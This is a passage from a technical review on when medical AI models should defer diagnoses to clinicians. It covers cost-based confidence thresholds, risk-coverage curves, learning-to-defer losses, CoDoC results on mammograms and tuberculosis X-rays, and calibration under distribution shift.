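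Confidence must therefore reach 95.6% for a "benign" decision but only 60% for a "malignant" one. A single cut-off at 90% would wrongly accept a "benign" prediction at 92% confidence, which has an expected loss of 7.2 units, and wrongly defer a "malignant" prediction at 80%, where accepting has an expected loss of only 2.

Separate thresholds can also help when all errors are equally serious. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off if the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a different threshold for each class. This would suit a model like the one Gupta and Ramdas describe, which is overconfident when it predicts one disease and underconfident when it predicts another.

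### Error targets and fixed budgets

Many hospitals would struggle to measure a missed cancer and ten minutes of a radiologist's time on the same scale. Franc and colleagues note this difficulty and analyse two alternatives. A hospital can set a target for the error rate among the cases the model decides, and automate as many cases as the target allows. Or it can fix the share of cases the model decides and minimise the error rate among them. Franc and colleagues prove that the best strategy in both settings, as in Chow's, is for the model to decide the cases whose expected cost is below a cut-off. The settings differ only in how the hospital finds that cut-off.

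An error target limits only the average error rate, so it can let the model decide cases that would be better sent to a specialist. In the local check, the 500 most confident answers were wrong 15% of the time and the next 300 were wrong 25% of the time. The error rate across all 800 was 18.75%, so a target of 20% would let the model decide them all. The extra 300 pass only because the first 500 bring the average down. At 100 units per error, each of those 300 cases costs an average of 25 units if the model decides it, compared with 10 if the specialist does.

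A rule such as "send the least confident 20% to a specialist" sets a fixed budget and depends only on the order of the scores, so recalibration normally doesn't change which cases are sent. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) confirmed this for a language model's stated confidence, where temperature scaling did not change the error rate at any level of coverage.

When there are more than two possible answers, temperature scaling can change how cases rank by confidence, because the new confidence depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other answers. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, a temperature of 3 lowers one case's confidence from 57.6% to 41.1% and another's from 51.2% to 42.8%, so the second case moves ahead. Probabilities of about 58%, 21% and 21% for the first case and 51%, 46% and 3% for the second produce these figures. The higher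 temperature raises the probability of both weaker answers in the first case, while the second case has only one strong alternative, which was already close to the top answer. Rabanser and Papernot expect such swaps to be very rare in practice, and they cannot happen with two answers.

A good confidence ranking can place most of a model's errors in the small share of cases sent for review. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports a language model that got 89 of 1,218 test prompts wrong, or 7.3%. Setting aside the least confident 20% of its answers left 25 errors among the other 975, a rate of 2.6%. The 243 answers set aside contained 64 errors, where a random 20% would have contained about 18. The most confident 427 answers contained no errors, although that result is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.7%. In this study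 the uncertain cases went to a larger model rather than to people.

A fixed budget keeps the specialist's workload steady, but quality can still fall. If a new scanner makes the model worse, the specialist still gets 20% of the scans, and the other 80% contain more errors. To check whether 20% is a sensible figure, the hospital has to compare the model's accuracy on cases just above the cut-off with the specialist's, which requires observed frequencies or a calibrated score.

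### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve shows the results for every possible budget. The horizontal axis is coverage, the share of cases the model decides, and the vertical axis is the error rate among those cases. For the local check, the error rate is 21% at full coverage, 18.75% at 80% and 15% at 50%. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it (AURC), where lower is better. The small language model's AURC was 0.0128, and a perfect ranking of the same answers would have given 0.0028.

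Franc and colleagues point out that the AURC is the error rate to expect if someone picks the coverage at random, which hospitals don't do. A hospital with few radiologists might only consider coverage above 90%, but one model can have a better AURC than another because it makes fewer errors at 30% coverage.

The curve also leaves out the deferred cases. With a reasonable ranking, the error rate keeps falling as the model decides fewer cases, so the curve always favours deferring more. Suppose that specialists get 18% of the hospital's scans wrong, whichever scans they receive:

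| Share the model decides | Model's error rate on these | Model's errors | Specialists' errors | Total errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21% | 210 | 0 | 210 |
| 80% | 18.75% | 150 | 36 | 186 |
| 50% | 15% | 75 | 90 | 165 |
| 0% | – | 0 | 180 | 180 |

Total errors are lowest when the model decides half of the scans. Deferring more would move scans from a model that gets 15% of them wrong to people who get 18% wrong. If the hospital deferred half of the scans at random, there would be 195 errors, so using the confidence score to choose them avoids 30 errors.

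### Scoring the model and its readers together

Konuk, Welch and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, drew this kind of curve from real readings. They presented the work at MICCAI, a conference on medical imaging. Their joint curve adds the model's errors on the cases it decides to the doctors' errors on the rest:

joint risk(τ) = R_m(τ) + R_h(τ),

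where τ is the coverage and both terms are shares of all cases.

The data were 17,119 ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients at 20 centres in eight countries, with the true diagnosis from tissue examination. Sixty-six doctors, half of them experts, read the scans, with about 14 reading each one. The researchers trained neural networks with seven methods of estimating confidence. They tested the networks on patients from the centres and devices used in training, on two hospitals excluded from training, and on 15 ultrasound devices also excluded.

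In all three tests, the model and doctors together did better than either alone. The clearest gain was on unseen devices, where the combination improved the F1 score by about 4% over both the model and the doctors, and took 75% less of the doctors' time than having them read every scan. (F1 combines the share of cancers found with the share of "malignant" answers that are right.) Each curve of joint performance had a peak, and sending doctors more scans past that point made the results worse. On scans from familiar hospitals and devices, the model alone beat the doctors alone. That advantage disappeared on unfamiliar ones, where the best combination relied more on the doctors.

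The choice of confidence method made little difference. The largest probability from an ordinary network did about as well as more elaborate methods on familiar data, though an ensemble did slightly better at unseen hospitals. The best coverage varied much more, from 60% for one method to 95% for temperature scaling. The usual measures also predicted joint performance poorly. On familiar data, the network that best separated its own right and wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.798, had the lowest F1 score and the lowest joint score of the seven. These comparisons are based on 278 patients and the joint scores were close, so the exact order of the methods means little.

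In their reply to the conference's reviewers, Konuk and colleagues wrote that a threshold chosen on validation cases came close to the best possible result on new patients from the same centres. At unseen hospitals it sent too few scans to doctors, although the model and doctors together still did better than either alone. Konuk and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold on a small set of local cases, read by doctors about as experienced as those who will use the system. Experience matters because the experts' F1 score was on average 5 points higher than that of the other doctors.

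One reviewer objected that the method needs a human reading of every test case, which few hospitals have. The reviewer added that doctors usually make the final diagnosis themselves, with the model as an aid. Konuk and colleagues replied that testing that arrangement would take a costly prospective study, and that they expect hospitals to use models as first readers within a few years. They also simulated a different arrangement, in which a model and a less experienced doctor both assess each patient and an expert decides if they disagree or the model abstains. The simulation showed the same general pattern, but the results depended less on the choice of method and threshold.

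All of these results come from replaying existing readings. For each deferred scan, the analysis used the reading of a randomly chosen doctor among those who had read it. A doctor who receives only scans that are difficult for a model may read them more carefully or tire sooner, and the replay cannot capture either effect.

*READY or Not* (2026), a later paper on AI agents in companies, makes the same criticism of deferral rates. It argues that the share of cases a system escalates cannot show whether the system is acceptable, because it leaves out what happens to those cases. Its method also models the outcome of human review and evaluates the people and the system together.

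### When withholding uncertain answers makes things worse

The error rate does not always fall as the model decides fewer cases. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) states that raising the threshold never lowers accuracy among the accepted cases if and only if there are no "inversion zones". An inversion zone is a band of confidence in which the model is more accurate than it is across all the cases above the band.

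Raising the threshold can lower the model's accuracy on the cases it keeps if it is more accurate on the cases sent to a person. Suppose the model is right on 85% of 500 scans with confidence above 90%, and on 90% of 300 scans with confidence between 70% and 90%. With a threshold of 70%, its accuracy across all 800 is 86.9%. Raising the threshold to 90% sends the 300 scans to a person, and the model's accuracy on the rest is 85%. A hospital can look for bands with higher accuracy at lower confidence in the table it made to check calibration, although such a difference between two small groups may be chance.

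The condition covers only accuracy. If most patients are healthy, accuracy can rise even as the predictions become worse at separating sick patients from healthy ones. In the intensive-care test of MedFuse, withholding uncertain predictions worsened this separation.

Doku tested the condition on 10,000 hospital stays from MIMIC-IV, a public set of patient records. A model assigned each stay to one of 12 care pathways, as a first step in deciding whether to authorise treatment. There were no inversions, and accuracy rose steadily with the threshold:

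| Confidence threshold | Share the model decides | Accuracy on these |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 34.8% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 64.3% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86.4% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 98.6% |

The scores were also fairly well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 3.2 points. But the model was correct on only a third of the stays, so it could safely decide very few of them, at most 233 of the 10,000 at the 0.90 threshold from the cost example. A threshold is trustworthy when the scores are calibrated and have no inversions, but how much work it saves depends on how often the model is right.

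Doku found the failure in a model that predicted later film ratings from earlier ones. The model's confidence was based on how many ratings it had already seen for the user and the film. Withholding the least confident 10% of predictions reduced the typical error slightly, from 1.027 to 1.021, but withholding 25% raised it to 1.035. Doku's explanation is that a count of past ratings shows where data are scarce but not where tastes have changed. For users new to the model, for whom scarce data was the main problem, withholding more predictions steadily reduced the error from 1.057 to 1.012.

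Updating the thresholds on recent ratings did not help, because the ranking was wrong. Disagreement among five models trained from different starting points was a much better signal, and withholding the 25% of cases with the most disagreement cut the error from 1.024 to 1.001. A hospital might have the same problem if its model's confidence reflected how many similar patients were in its training data and treatment had since changed. This is an extrapolation, because the evidence for this failure comes mainly from one set of film ratings. Doku also ran every test on stored data.

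### When readers are few

The cost rule doesn't account for how many specialists are available. If a threshold of 0.90 sends them 250 scans a day and they can read only 200, the backlog grows by 50 every day. A fixed budget avoids this on average, but it sends the same share of scans whether the specialists are idle or overwhelmed.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out how the threshold should move with the queue. In their model a wrong answer costs c_e, a review has a fixed cost, and each waiting case adds a further cost for every period it waits. They combine the cost of a review with the extra waiting it causes for later cases into a single amount M, the marginal cost of deferral. The best rule is to defer a case if the model's chance of being right is below

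1 − M/c_e.

M grows with the queue, so the threshold falls. This is the earlier cost rule with a cost added for delay, except that the experts here never make mistakes. In the first cost example, where a wrong answer costs 100 units, if each deferral caused delays that cost other patients 5 units, the cost of deferring would rise from 10 to 15 and the threshold would fall from 0.90 to 0.85. The hospital would then let the model decide some scans that would go to a specialist on a quieter day.

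In the main experiments, a wrong answer adds 1 to the loss, a review adds 0.25 and each period of waiting adds 0.03. Without a queue, the confidence threshold would be 75%. When experts finish a case in only 35% of periods, the formula gives a threshold of at most 69%, which falls further as cases pile up.

The system also has to estimate how accurate the model is at each level of confidence, using only the cases that experts review. If the first few reviews overstate the model's accuracy at one level, the system stops deferring cases at that level and never gets the evidence that would correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a deliberately low estimate of accuracy until enough reviews have come back, so the system keeps sending experts cases from levels with few reviews. A hospital could get similar protection by having specialists read a random sample of the scans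 the model has decided.

They tested the method in simulations with small Qwen language models. The models answered each question 20 times, and the agreement between answers served as the confidence score. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, this score was badly calibrated. When all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. Below full agreement, accuracy barely changed with the score. A rule that treated the score as the true probability of a correct answer had 20 to 65 times the regret of their best method, where regret is the extra loss compared with a system that knows the true accuracies from the start. On two sets of mathematics questions, where the score was more informative, this rule was competitive.

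The simulated experts were always right and worked at the same average speed regardless of the case. Saketos and colleagues note that low-confidence answers may take people longer to review. If so, the queue would grow faster than their model predicts, because most of the cases sent to the experts are low-confidence ones.

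## Learning when the person is likelier to be right than the model

The cost rule 1 − h − c/L uses one error rate, h, for every scan a specialist reads. But specialists get some scans wrong far more often than others, and these are often the scans the model also gets wrong. If a scan is blurred, the model's confidence will be low, but the specialist has to read the same blurred image. Deferring that scan uses up one of the specialist's readings and may even lead to a worse answer.

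*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of melanomas that lack the usual pigment. A model that is often wrong about them will have low confidence, so a confidence threshold sends them to a doctor. If the doctor gets even more of them wrong, patients would be better off with the model's uncertain answer.

### Comparing the model and the doctor on each case

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove which rule makes the fewest errors when all errors count equally and readings are free. It defers case x if

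P(doctor is right | x) ≥ max_y P(Y = y | x).

The right-hand side is the probability of the likeliest diagnosis given the scan, which a good model's confidence approximates. Three invented types of scan show how this differs from a fixed confidence threshold of 90%:

| Scan | Model's chance of being right | Doctor's chance of being right | Fixed 90% threshold | Comparison rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
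| Blurred image | 60% | 55% | Doctor | Model |
| Rare tumour type | 70% | 88% | Doctor | Doctor |
| Common cyst | 92% | 98% | Model | Doctor |

With 100 scans of each type, the fixed threshold leads to 45 + 12 + 8 = 65 errors and the comparison rule leads to 40 + 12 + 2 = 54. No other threshold would match the comparison rule, because any threshold that defers the scans at 70% and 92% confidence also defers those at 60%.

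If readings have a cost, one is justified only when the doctor's lead over the model is larger than c/L, the cost of a reading divided by the cost of an error. With the earlier figure of 0.02, the decisions in the table stay the same. If c/L were 0.1, or 10 points, the doctor's 6-point lead on the common cysts would be too small to justify a reading.

The hospital has to estimate both columns of probabilities. A calibrated confidence score from the model supplies the first. To estimate the second, the hospital needs many similar past scans, each with a doctor's answer and the true diagnosis.

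### Training a model to defer

Madras and colleagues called this approach learning to defer. In the older approach, which goes back to Chow, every rejected case adds the same fixed penalty to the model's training loss. They replaced the penalty with the loss from the doctor's actual answer:

total loss = Σ_i [(1 − s_i) × model's loss on case i + s_i × doctor's loss on case i],

where s_i is 1 if the system defers case i and 0 if it does not. If the doctor's loss is the same on every case, this becomes the older method again. Otherwise training favours deferring the cases where the doctor does better.

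The decision to defer, s_i, is hard to train when it must be 0 or 1, because a small change in the network usually leaves every s_i unchanged. Madras and colleagues therefore had the network produce a probability of deferring. Mozannar and Sontag point out that the resulting loss is not consistent, so minimising it may not give the best rule even with unlimited data.

They proposed a loss that does, by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. For K diagnoses the network produces K + 1 shares that add up to 1. The loss for a case is

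−log(share of the true diagnosis) − [1 if the doctor was right, otherwise 0] × log(share of "defer").

When the doctor was wrong, the second term disappears and training only raises the share of the true diagnosis. When the doctor was right, training raises both. Mozannar and Sontag show that the best possible shares are

P(Y = i | x) / (1 + d) for diagnosis i, and d / (1 + d) for "defer",

where d is the doctor's chance of being right. Dividing everything by 1 + d keeps the order the same, so the network defers exactly when the comparison rule would. For the rare tumour in the table, the best diagnosis gets 0.70/1.88 = 37% and "defer" gets 0.88/1.88 = 47%, so the scan correctly goes to the doctor.

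The 47% share understates the doctor's chance of being right. In theory, the hospital can recover that chance by dividing the share by 1 minus the share, which gives 88% again. But a trained network only approximates the ideal shares, and if it produced 52% for "defer", the same calculation would put the doctor's chance at 108%.

*Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) addresses this by giving the network a separate yes-or-no output for each diagnosis, plus one for whether the doctor will be right. The outputs no longer have to sum to one, so the last one directly estimates the probability that the doctor is right. A hospital needs that estimate to account for the cost of a reading or to choose between two doctors.

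These methods train the classifier and the deferral rule together, which can matter when the classifier is too simple to handle every patient. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of patients, the larger of which the doctor always diagnoses correctly. A classifier that can only separate diagnoses with a straight line is likely to do badly on both groups if it is trained on all the patients. Training it together with the deferral rule lets it fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the doctor. Training the classifier first and comparing confidences afterwards would not find this division.

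The consistency guarantee applies to models flexible enough to represent any rule. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that the early losses, and their extensions to several experts, lack a second guarantee, realizable H-consistency. Without it, minimising these losses may not find a classifier and deferral rule that together make no errors, even if the class of models being trained contains such a pair.

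### CoDoC, a deferral rule for a finished model

Hospitals usually cannot retrain a diagnostic model they buy, because of regulation or because the manufacturer keeps the model's internals private. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) introduces CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), a deferral rule that can be added to a finished model without retraining it. Most of the team worked at Google and DeepMind, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version in 2023.

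CoDoC learns from past cases and needs only three facts about each: the model's score for disease between 0 and 1, the clinician's decision, and the true diagnosis from a biopsy or another reference test. It does not use the images. The finished model has an operating point, which is the score above which it answers "disease". The aim is to maximise

λ × sensitivity + (1 − λ) × specificity,

where sensitivity is the share of sick patients the whole system identifies, specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets the balance.

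For each score z, an advantage function A(z) gives the change in this total from deferring cases with that score. Below the operating point the model answers "healthy", so deferral makes a difference only when the clinician says "disease":

A(z) = λ × f(z, clinician says "disease" | sick) − (1 − λ) × f(z, clinician says "disease" | healthy).

Above it the model answers "disease", so deferral matters only when the clinician says "healthy":

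A(z) = (1 − λ) × f(z, clinician says "healthy" | healthy) − λ × f(z, clinician says "healthy" | sick).

Here f is the density of such cases at score z, among all sick or all healthy patients. CoDoC defers wherever A(z) is positive.

Suppose a hospital has past mammograms from 100 women with cancer and 10,000 without, an operating point of 0.5, and equal weights. Four score ranges might look like this, with changes in percentage points:

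| Score | Model's answer | Change in sensitivity from deferring | Change in specificity | Advantage | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | No cancer | 0 | −1.2 | −0.6 | Model |
| 0.3–0.4 | No cancer | +6 | −0.2 | +2.9 | Doctor |
| 0.5–0.6 | Cancer | −1 | +2.4 | +0.7 | Doctor |
| 0.9–1.0 | Cancer | −4 | +0.1 | −2.0 | Model |

In the second row, doctors found 6 cancers that the model would have missed and recalled 20 healthy women whom it would have cleared. In the last row, the model flagged 4 cancers that doctors had missed, so deferring would miss them. The resulting rule is to defer the middle scores and let the model decide the very low and very high ones. With equal weights and 100 times as many healthy women as sick ones, one missed cancer counts as much as 100 false alarms. A hospital that wants a different ratio has to change λ.

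### Why smoothing helps when cancers are few

Fixed score ranges are crude because a case at 0.39 counts fully towards one range and not at all towards the next. CoDoC instead uses kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump at each case's score and adds up the bumps to estimate f.

A simpler method is threshold search, which tries many limits for the deferred range and keeps those that would have worked best on past cases. When cancers are few, many limits work equally well. Suppose doctors found only four cancers that the model missed, with scores of 0.31, 0.34, 0.38 and 0.45. Below 0.31, deferring next changes the result at 0.12, where a doctor recalled a healthy woman. Any lower limit between 0.12 and 0.31 would therefore give the same result on these cases. But if a new patient has a cancer that scores 0.20, whether a doctor sees her mammogram depends on which of these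 limits was chosen.

With smoothing, the influence of the four cancers fades gradually below 0.31 and that of the healthy woman fades above 0.12, so the advantage function crosses zero at a definite point between those two values. That point depends on the width of the bumps, which Dvijotham and colleagues chose by checking performance on separate validation cases. The two methods gave nearly identical results on large data sets, but smoothing did better on new cases in a US mammography set with only 26 cancers for tuning.

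### Results on past mammograms

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women screened at two centres in England between 2012 and 2015. Biopsies confirmed breast cancer in 414 of them within 39 months. In the UK, two people read each mammogram and a third may settle the decision. CoDoC chose between the model's answer and the recorded outcome of this whole process.

*Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) reports that CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than standard reading, with no loss of true positives, and left clinicians two-thirds fewer cases to read. In the preprint, readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman, and recalls for further tests fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women. Specificity in the preprint's table was 96.1% for double reading and 96.9% with CoDoC, which implies a somewhat smaller drop in false positives of about 21%.

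With a different setting, CoDoC raised sensitivity from 67.6% to 71.0%, but specificity fell from 96.1% to 95.1%. Dvijotham and colleagues count this as better sensitivity with no worse specificity, because their statistical test allowed specificity to drop by up to 5 percentage points. A 1-point drop is substantial in screening because nearly everyone screened is healthy. False positives rose from 3.9% to 4.9% of healthy women, an increase of about a quarter.

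The researchers also tested CoDoC at a US screening centre whose patients were not in the model's training data. The model alone did worse there than on familiar patients. They left the model unchanged and fitted only the deferral rule to 8,783 local cases, including 139 cancers. On the test cases, CoDoC's specificity was 3.2 percentage points higher than the single reader's, with no significant loss of sensitivity, and a person had to read fewer than half of the mammograms.

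### Results on chest X-rays for tuberculosis

The tuberculosis evaluation covered 23,954 people aged 15 or over who attended three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Half of the cases were used to fit the rule and half to test it. Everyone had a chest X-ray and a molecular sputum test, whose result was taken as the correct diagnosis. In routine use, a radiologist or a model reads the X-ray first to decide who needs the more expensive sputum test. Five commercial models and a group of three radiologists had read all the X-rays.

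CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of the five models, without a significant loss of sensitivity. Specificity rose by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points, and a radiologist had to read between a quarter and a third of the X-rays. These gains came even though all five models were more accurate overall than the radiologists.

For the two most accurate models, CoDoC did not improve on the model alone. Specificity rose by almost 3 points, but sensitivity fell by about 1 point, and changing the model's own operating point produces the same kind of trade-off.

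Dvijotham and colleagues tested whether a better rule could have helped by letting CoDoC defer up to ten separate score ranges, fitted directly to the test cases. This gave CoDoC an unfair advantage, so the result is close to an upper limit for any rule that uses only the model's score. For the two best models, that limit was barely above the model's own performance. A hospital can run the same check on its past cases before it sets up a deferral system. A poor result rules out only rules that use the score alone, since the images might still show which X-rays a radiologist would read better.

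All of these tests reused past decisions, as did the ovarian-scan study by Konuk and colleagues, so they cannot show how clinicians would read cases if they received only the deferred ones. Dvijotham and Cemgil say the work is purely theoretical and that none of it took place in a clinic.

### How much the deferral rule has to know

Delegation is attractive because each answer comes from either the model or the doctor, so if both are calibrated, every answer comes from a calibrated source. The difficulty is then choosing between them. Nalisnick and colleagues use the same notion of calibration relative to a grouping of cases, so a deferral rule is calibrated if, in each group, the probability it gives that the doctor is right equals the doctor's average accuracy. They prove that such a rule makes the fewest errors if and only if no group mixes cases where the doctor is better with cases where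 the model is better.

Suppose the model gets 82% of scans right in women both before and after menopause, while the doctor gets 95% right in one group and 65% in the other, and the groups are the same size. A rule that treats all the women as one group estimates the doctor's accuracy at 80%. That estimate is perfectly calibrated, but it is below 82%, so the rule never defers to the doctor and the system is right 82% of the time. A rule that separates the groups sends the first to the doctor, leaves the second to the model, and is right 88.5% of the time. It needs to divide them further only if the doctor's accuracy crosses 82% within one of them.

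As the doctor becomes more expert, she may notice finer details that determine whether she beats the model, and the deferral rule has to detect those details too. Nalisnick and colleagues note that a rule able to do this may have learned so much of what she knows that her involvement becomes unnecessary.

They also recommend giving the rule both the scan and the model's output, because the rule has to compare the doctor's accuracy with the model's at each level of the model's confidence. Madras and colleagues did this, but most later systems estimate the doctor's accuracy from the scan alone.

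CoDoC has the opposite limitation, since it groups cases only by the model's score. In the UK data, the model's specificity was significantly lower than the readers' for women over 70. CoDoC deferred more of these women's cases, even though age was not one of its inputs, and recovered much of the difference, but it did not beat the reader. It made the same deferral decision for a younger and an older woman with the same score, even if the reader was better than the model for only one of them.

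### When the doctor has information the system lacks

Doctors often know things about a patient that the model isn't given, such as what she said during the examination. This is one of the main reasons to involve a doctor, but it also makes it hard to know when one is needed.

Suppose a system cannot distinguish between the scans in a group, and the model gets 80% of them right. For half of these patients, the doctor can compare the scan with an earlier one on film, and she gets 98% right. For the other half, she has nothing extra and gets 58% right. Her average is 78%, so the best rule available to the system leaves all the scans with the model, for an accuracy of 80%. If the rule could take into account which patients had earlier scans, it would send those patients' new scans to the doctor and reach 89%.

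More training data cannot close that gap of 9 points, because it would only make the estimate of 78% more precise. Nalisnick and colleagues show that a gap of this kind remains whenever the hidden information determines whether the doctor or the model is likelier to be right. It disappears if the same one is likelier to be right whatever the hidden information is. In this example, the hospital could also remove the gap by recording which patients have an earlier scan.

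The result compares deferral with an ideal system that has access to everything the doctor knows. A deferral system can still do better than either the model or the doctor alone, as CoDoC did on past mammograms.

### Combining the two answers

The hospital could also have both the doctor and the model assess each scan and combine their answers. Nalisnick and colleagues analyse a method by Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers that does this with Bayes' rule:

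P(diagnosis y | both answers) ∝ P(doctor's answer | y) × model's probability of y.

The first factor comes from a record of how often the doctor gives each answer for each true diagnosis. Suppose the model gives a 30% probability of cancer and the doctor answers "malignant". If she gives that answer for 90% of malignant tumours and 20% of benign ones, the combined probability of cancer is 0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 66%.

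This method works best when the doctor and the model use different information. If both rely on the same image, the doctor's answer partly repeats evidence already in the model's probability, so the formula counts that evidence twice. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that even perfect model probabilities become miscalibrated when the formula combines them with an informative answer from someone who saw only the same image.

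They found the same effect in 28,997 classifications of everyday photographs by 145 people. They varied a network's calibration by changing its temperature, and the best-calibrated version never gave the best predictions when combined with people's classifications. In a second experiment, on images of skin lesions, a second classifier stood in for the doctor. The best-calibrated image model gave the best combination when this classifier used only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's position, but the worst-calibrated version gave the most accurate combination when the classifier used the same image as the model.

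The combined probability also leaves out some of the doctor's knowledge, whether or not she and the model share information. She gives a one-word answer, so "malignant" enters the formula the same way whether she was 55% or 99% sure. Asking for several independent opinions would recover some of this knowledge but require more readings.

Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that combining the doctor's judgment with the model's suits cases where the doctor has a lot of extra information. But she must then read every scan, so combination saves her no work. A hospital short of radiologists may prefer deferral even if combination would be more accurate, and some economists favour dividing cases between doctors and models over showing doctors the model's advice. The theory assumes that the person and the model are calibrated and that neither changes over time. The experiments tested only combination,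 so the results on delegation are supported only by proofs.

### Deferral without training

Learning to defer also takes a lot of labelling. The usual methods for several experts need every expert to label the whole training set, so that the model can learn when each is likely to be right, and they must be retrained when the staff changes. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, avoid this with prediction sets. The model decides when the set for a case contains a single diagnosis, and when it contains several, the case goes to the expert who has been most accurate at telling those diagnoses apart.

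Suppose the set of possible diagnoses for a skin lesion is "melanoma" and "benign mole". One dermatologist is right on 80% of all lesions but only 70% of those involving these two diagnoses. Another is right on 65% of all lesions but 92% of those involving these two, so the lesion goes to her. A new dermatologist can join by labelling a modest number of test images, and no model has to be retrained.

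Bary and colleagues compared this method with trained deferral rules on two image collections. On everyday photographs, it needed 1,500 labels per expert instead of 50,000, and its accuracy was on average within 0.3 points of the best trained method. On skin lesions, it needed 840 labels instead of 8,000. It was slightly more accurate than every trained rule with two of the three networks tested, and slightly less accurate than the best one with the third. However, it sent 32% to 39% of the skin images to experts, compared with 7% to 15% for the strongest trained rule, so the extra readings offset part of the saving in labels.

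The headline figure of up to 91.3% fewer labels comes from a comparison with a trained rule that started from scratch. The version that started from an already trained network needed at least 11,407 labels to do reliably better, and compared with that version the saving is about 87%. The skin-lesion experts were also simulated, with accuracies from 14% to 80%, and real dermatologists may differ less in their strengths.

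The method assumes that an expert is equally good at all cases of the same diagnosis, so it cannot learn that a doctor struggles with melanomas that lack pigment. It also does not check whether the chosen expert is more likely than the model to be right on each case. When there are only two possible diagnoses, every uncertain scan has the same set of possible diagnoses, so the method sends them all to the doctor with the best overall record and loses its main advantage.

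### Biased experts and lopsided caseloads

If a doctor's errors fall mainly on one group of patients, deferring those patients to her brings her bias into the system's decisions. Madras and colleagues argue that a less biased model should defer less often for that group, even where its confidence is low. They add a penalty to the training loss for differences between groups in false-positive or false-negative rates, calculated from the final decisions of the model and the person together.

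The tests used simulated decision-makers, because data on real decisions were hard to obtain. One was accurate, one was strongly biased, and one was unreliable for some groups. Learning to defer made the whole system more accurate, fairer or both, compared with the older method of rejecting uncertain cases. The approach needs a true outcome that does not depend on the doctor's own judgement. If the hospital uses her past diagnoses as the truth, she will always appear to be right, and the rule will defer to her most readily where her bias is strongest.

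Deferral can also change how accurate people are. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) found that three common deferral methods defer too many of the cases that are rare in the training data. In a set of chest X-rays where about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung, the methods deferred 10% of all images but 38% to 48% of those with a collapsed lung. This may be sensible if the model is worse at recognising the condition, but the person then sees a very different mix of cases than in ordinary practice.

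To test how such a mix affects people, they asked 226 volunteers to sort 150 images of galaxies into "smooth" and "not smooth". One group received equal numbers of each type, one received 90% smooth galaxies, and one received 90% that were not smooth. People did worse on whichever type was common. They classified 79% of smooth galaxies correctly when few of the images were smooth, 72% when half were, and 62% when nearly all were. Across all images, accuracy was about 75% with the balanced mix and 65% with the lopsided ones.

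Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt a long run of identical answers. In the lopsided groups, the longer someone had given the same answer, the more often a switch to the other one was wrong. This explanation came from an exploratory analysis of volunteers who were not experts and received no feedback. Studies of airport security and breast screening have found the opposite, that people miss more of the targets when they are rare.

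The comparison rule estimates the doctor's chance of being right from past readings, but both patterns suggest that her accuracy may change once the rule alters which cases she sees. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the mix of cases may be uneven, or building the change in accuracy into the deferral method. A hospital would also have to keep checking her accuracy on the deferred cases, because records from before deferral cannot show it.

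## Flagging inputs unlike the training data

A deferral rule that works on past cases can fail on a case that resembles none of them. A hospital might set its threshold using scans from one ultrasound machine and then buy another, or a woman might have a type of tumour that was not in the training data. Researchers call inputs out-of-distribution when they differ from the training data in source, population or kind. If a system could detect these inputs, it could treat them separately, however confident the model was.

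### Why calibration does not carry over

Calibration depends on the population as well as the model. Suppose half of the women at a specialist centre have cancer, and the model is right 90% of the time when it answers "malignant, 90%". At a general hospital only 10% of the women have cancer, but benign and malignant tumours look the same as they do at the specialist centre. The odds of cancer before the scan fall from 1:1 to 1:9, so the odds after this answer fall from 9:1 to 1:1, and the answer is right only half of the time. A detector of unusual images would not help, because every scan looks ordinary.

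Changes in the images also worsen calibration. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained networks on two collections of everyday photographs and tested them on copies with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. Accuracy fell as the distortion grew, and ideally confidence would have fallen with it. Temperature scaling kept the calibration error low for slight distortions, but the error rose significantly for stronger ones. Ensembles of separately trained networks did best under strong distortion, and an ensemble of five gave most of the benefit. In another test, networks trained on handwritten digits were shown images from a completely different collection, and most methods still gave high-confidence answers.

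*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found the same weakness in newer, large models for satellite images. Under heavy cloud, one model's expected calibration error was 40.0 points before temperature scaling and 40.3 after. The developers had fitted the temperature on clear images, which contain no information about the effect of clouds. Ensembles helped only partly. Replacing the output layer with one based on a Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar accuracy.

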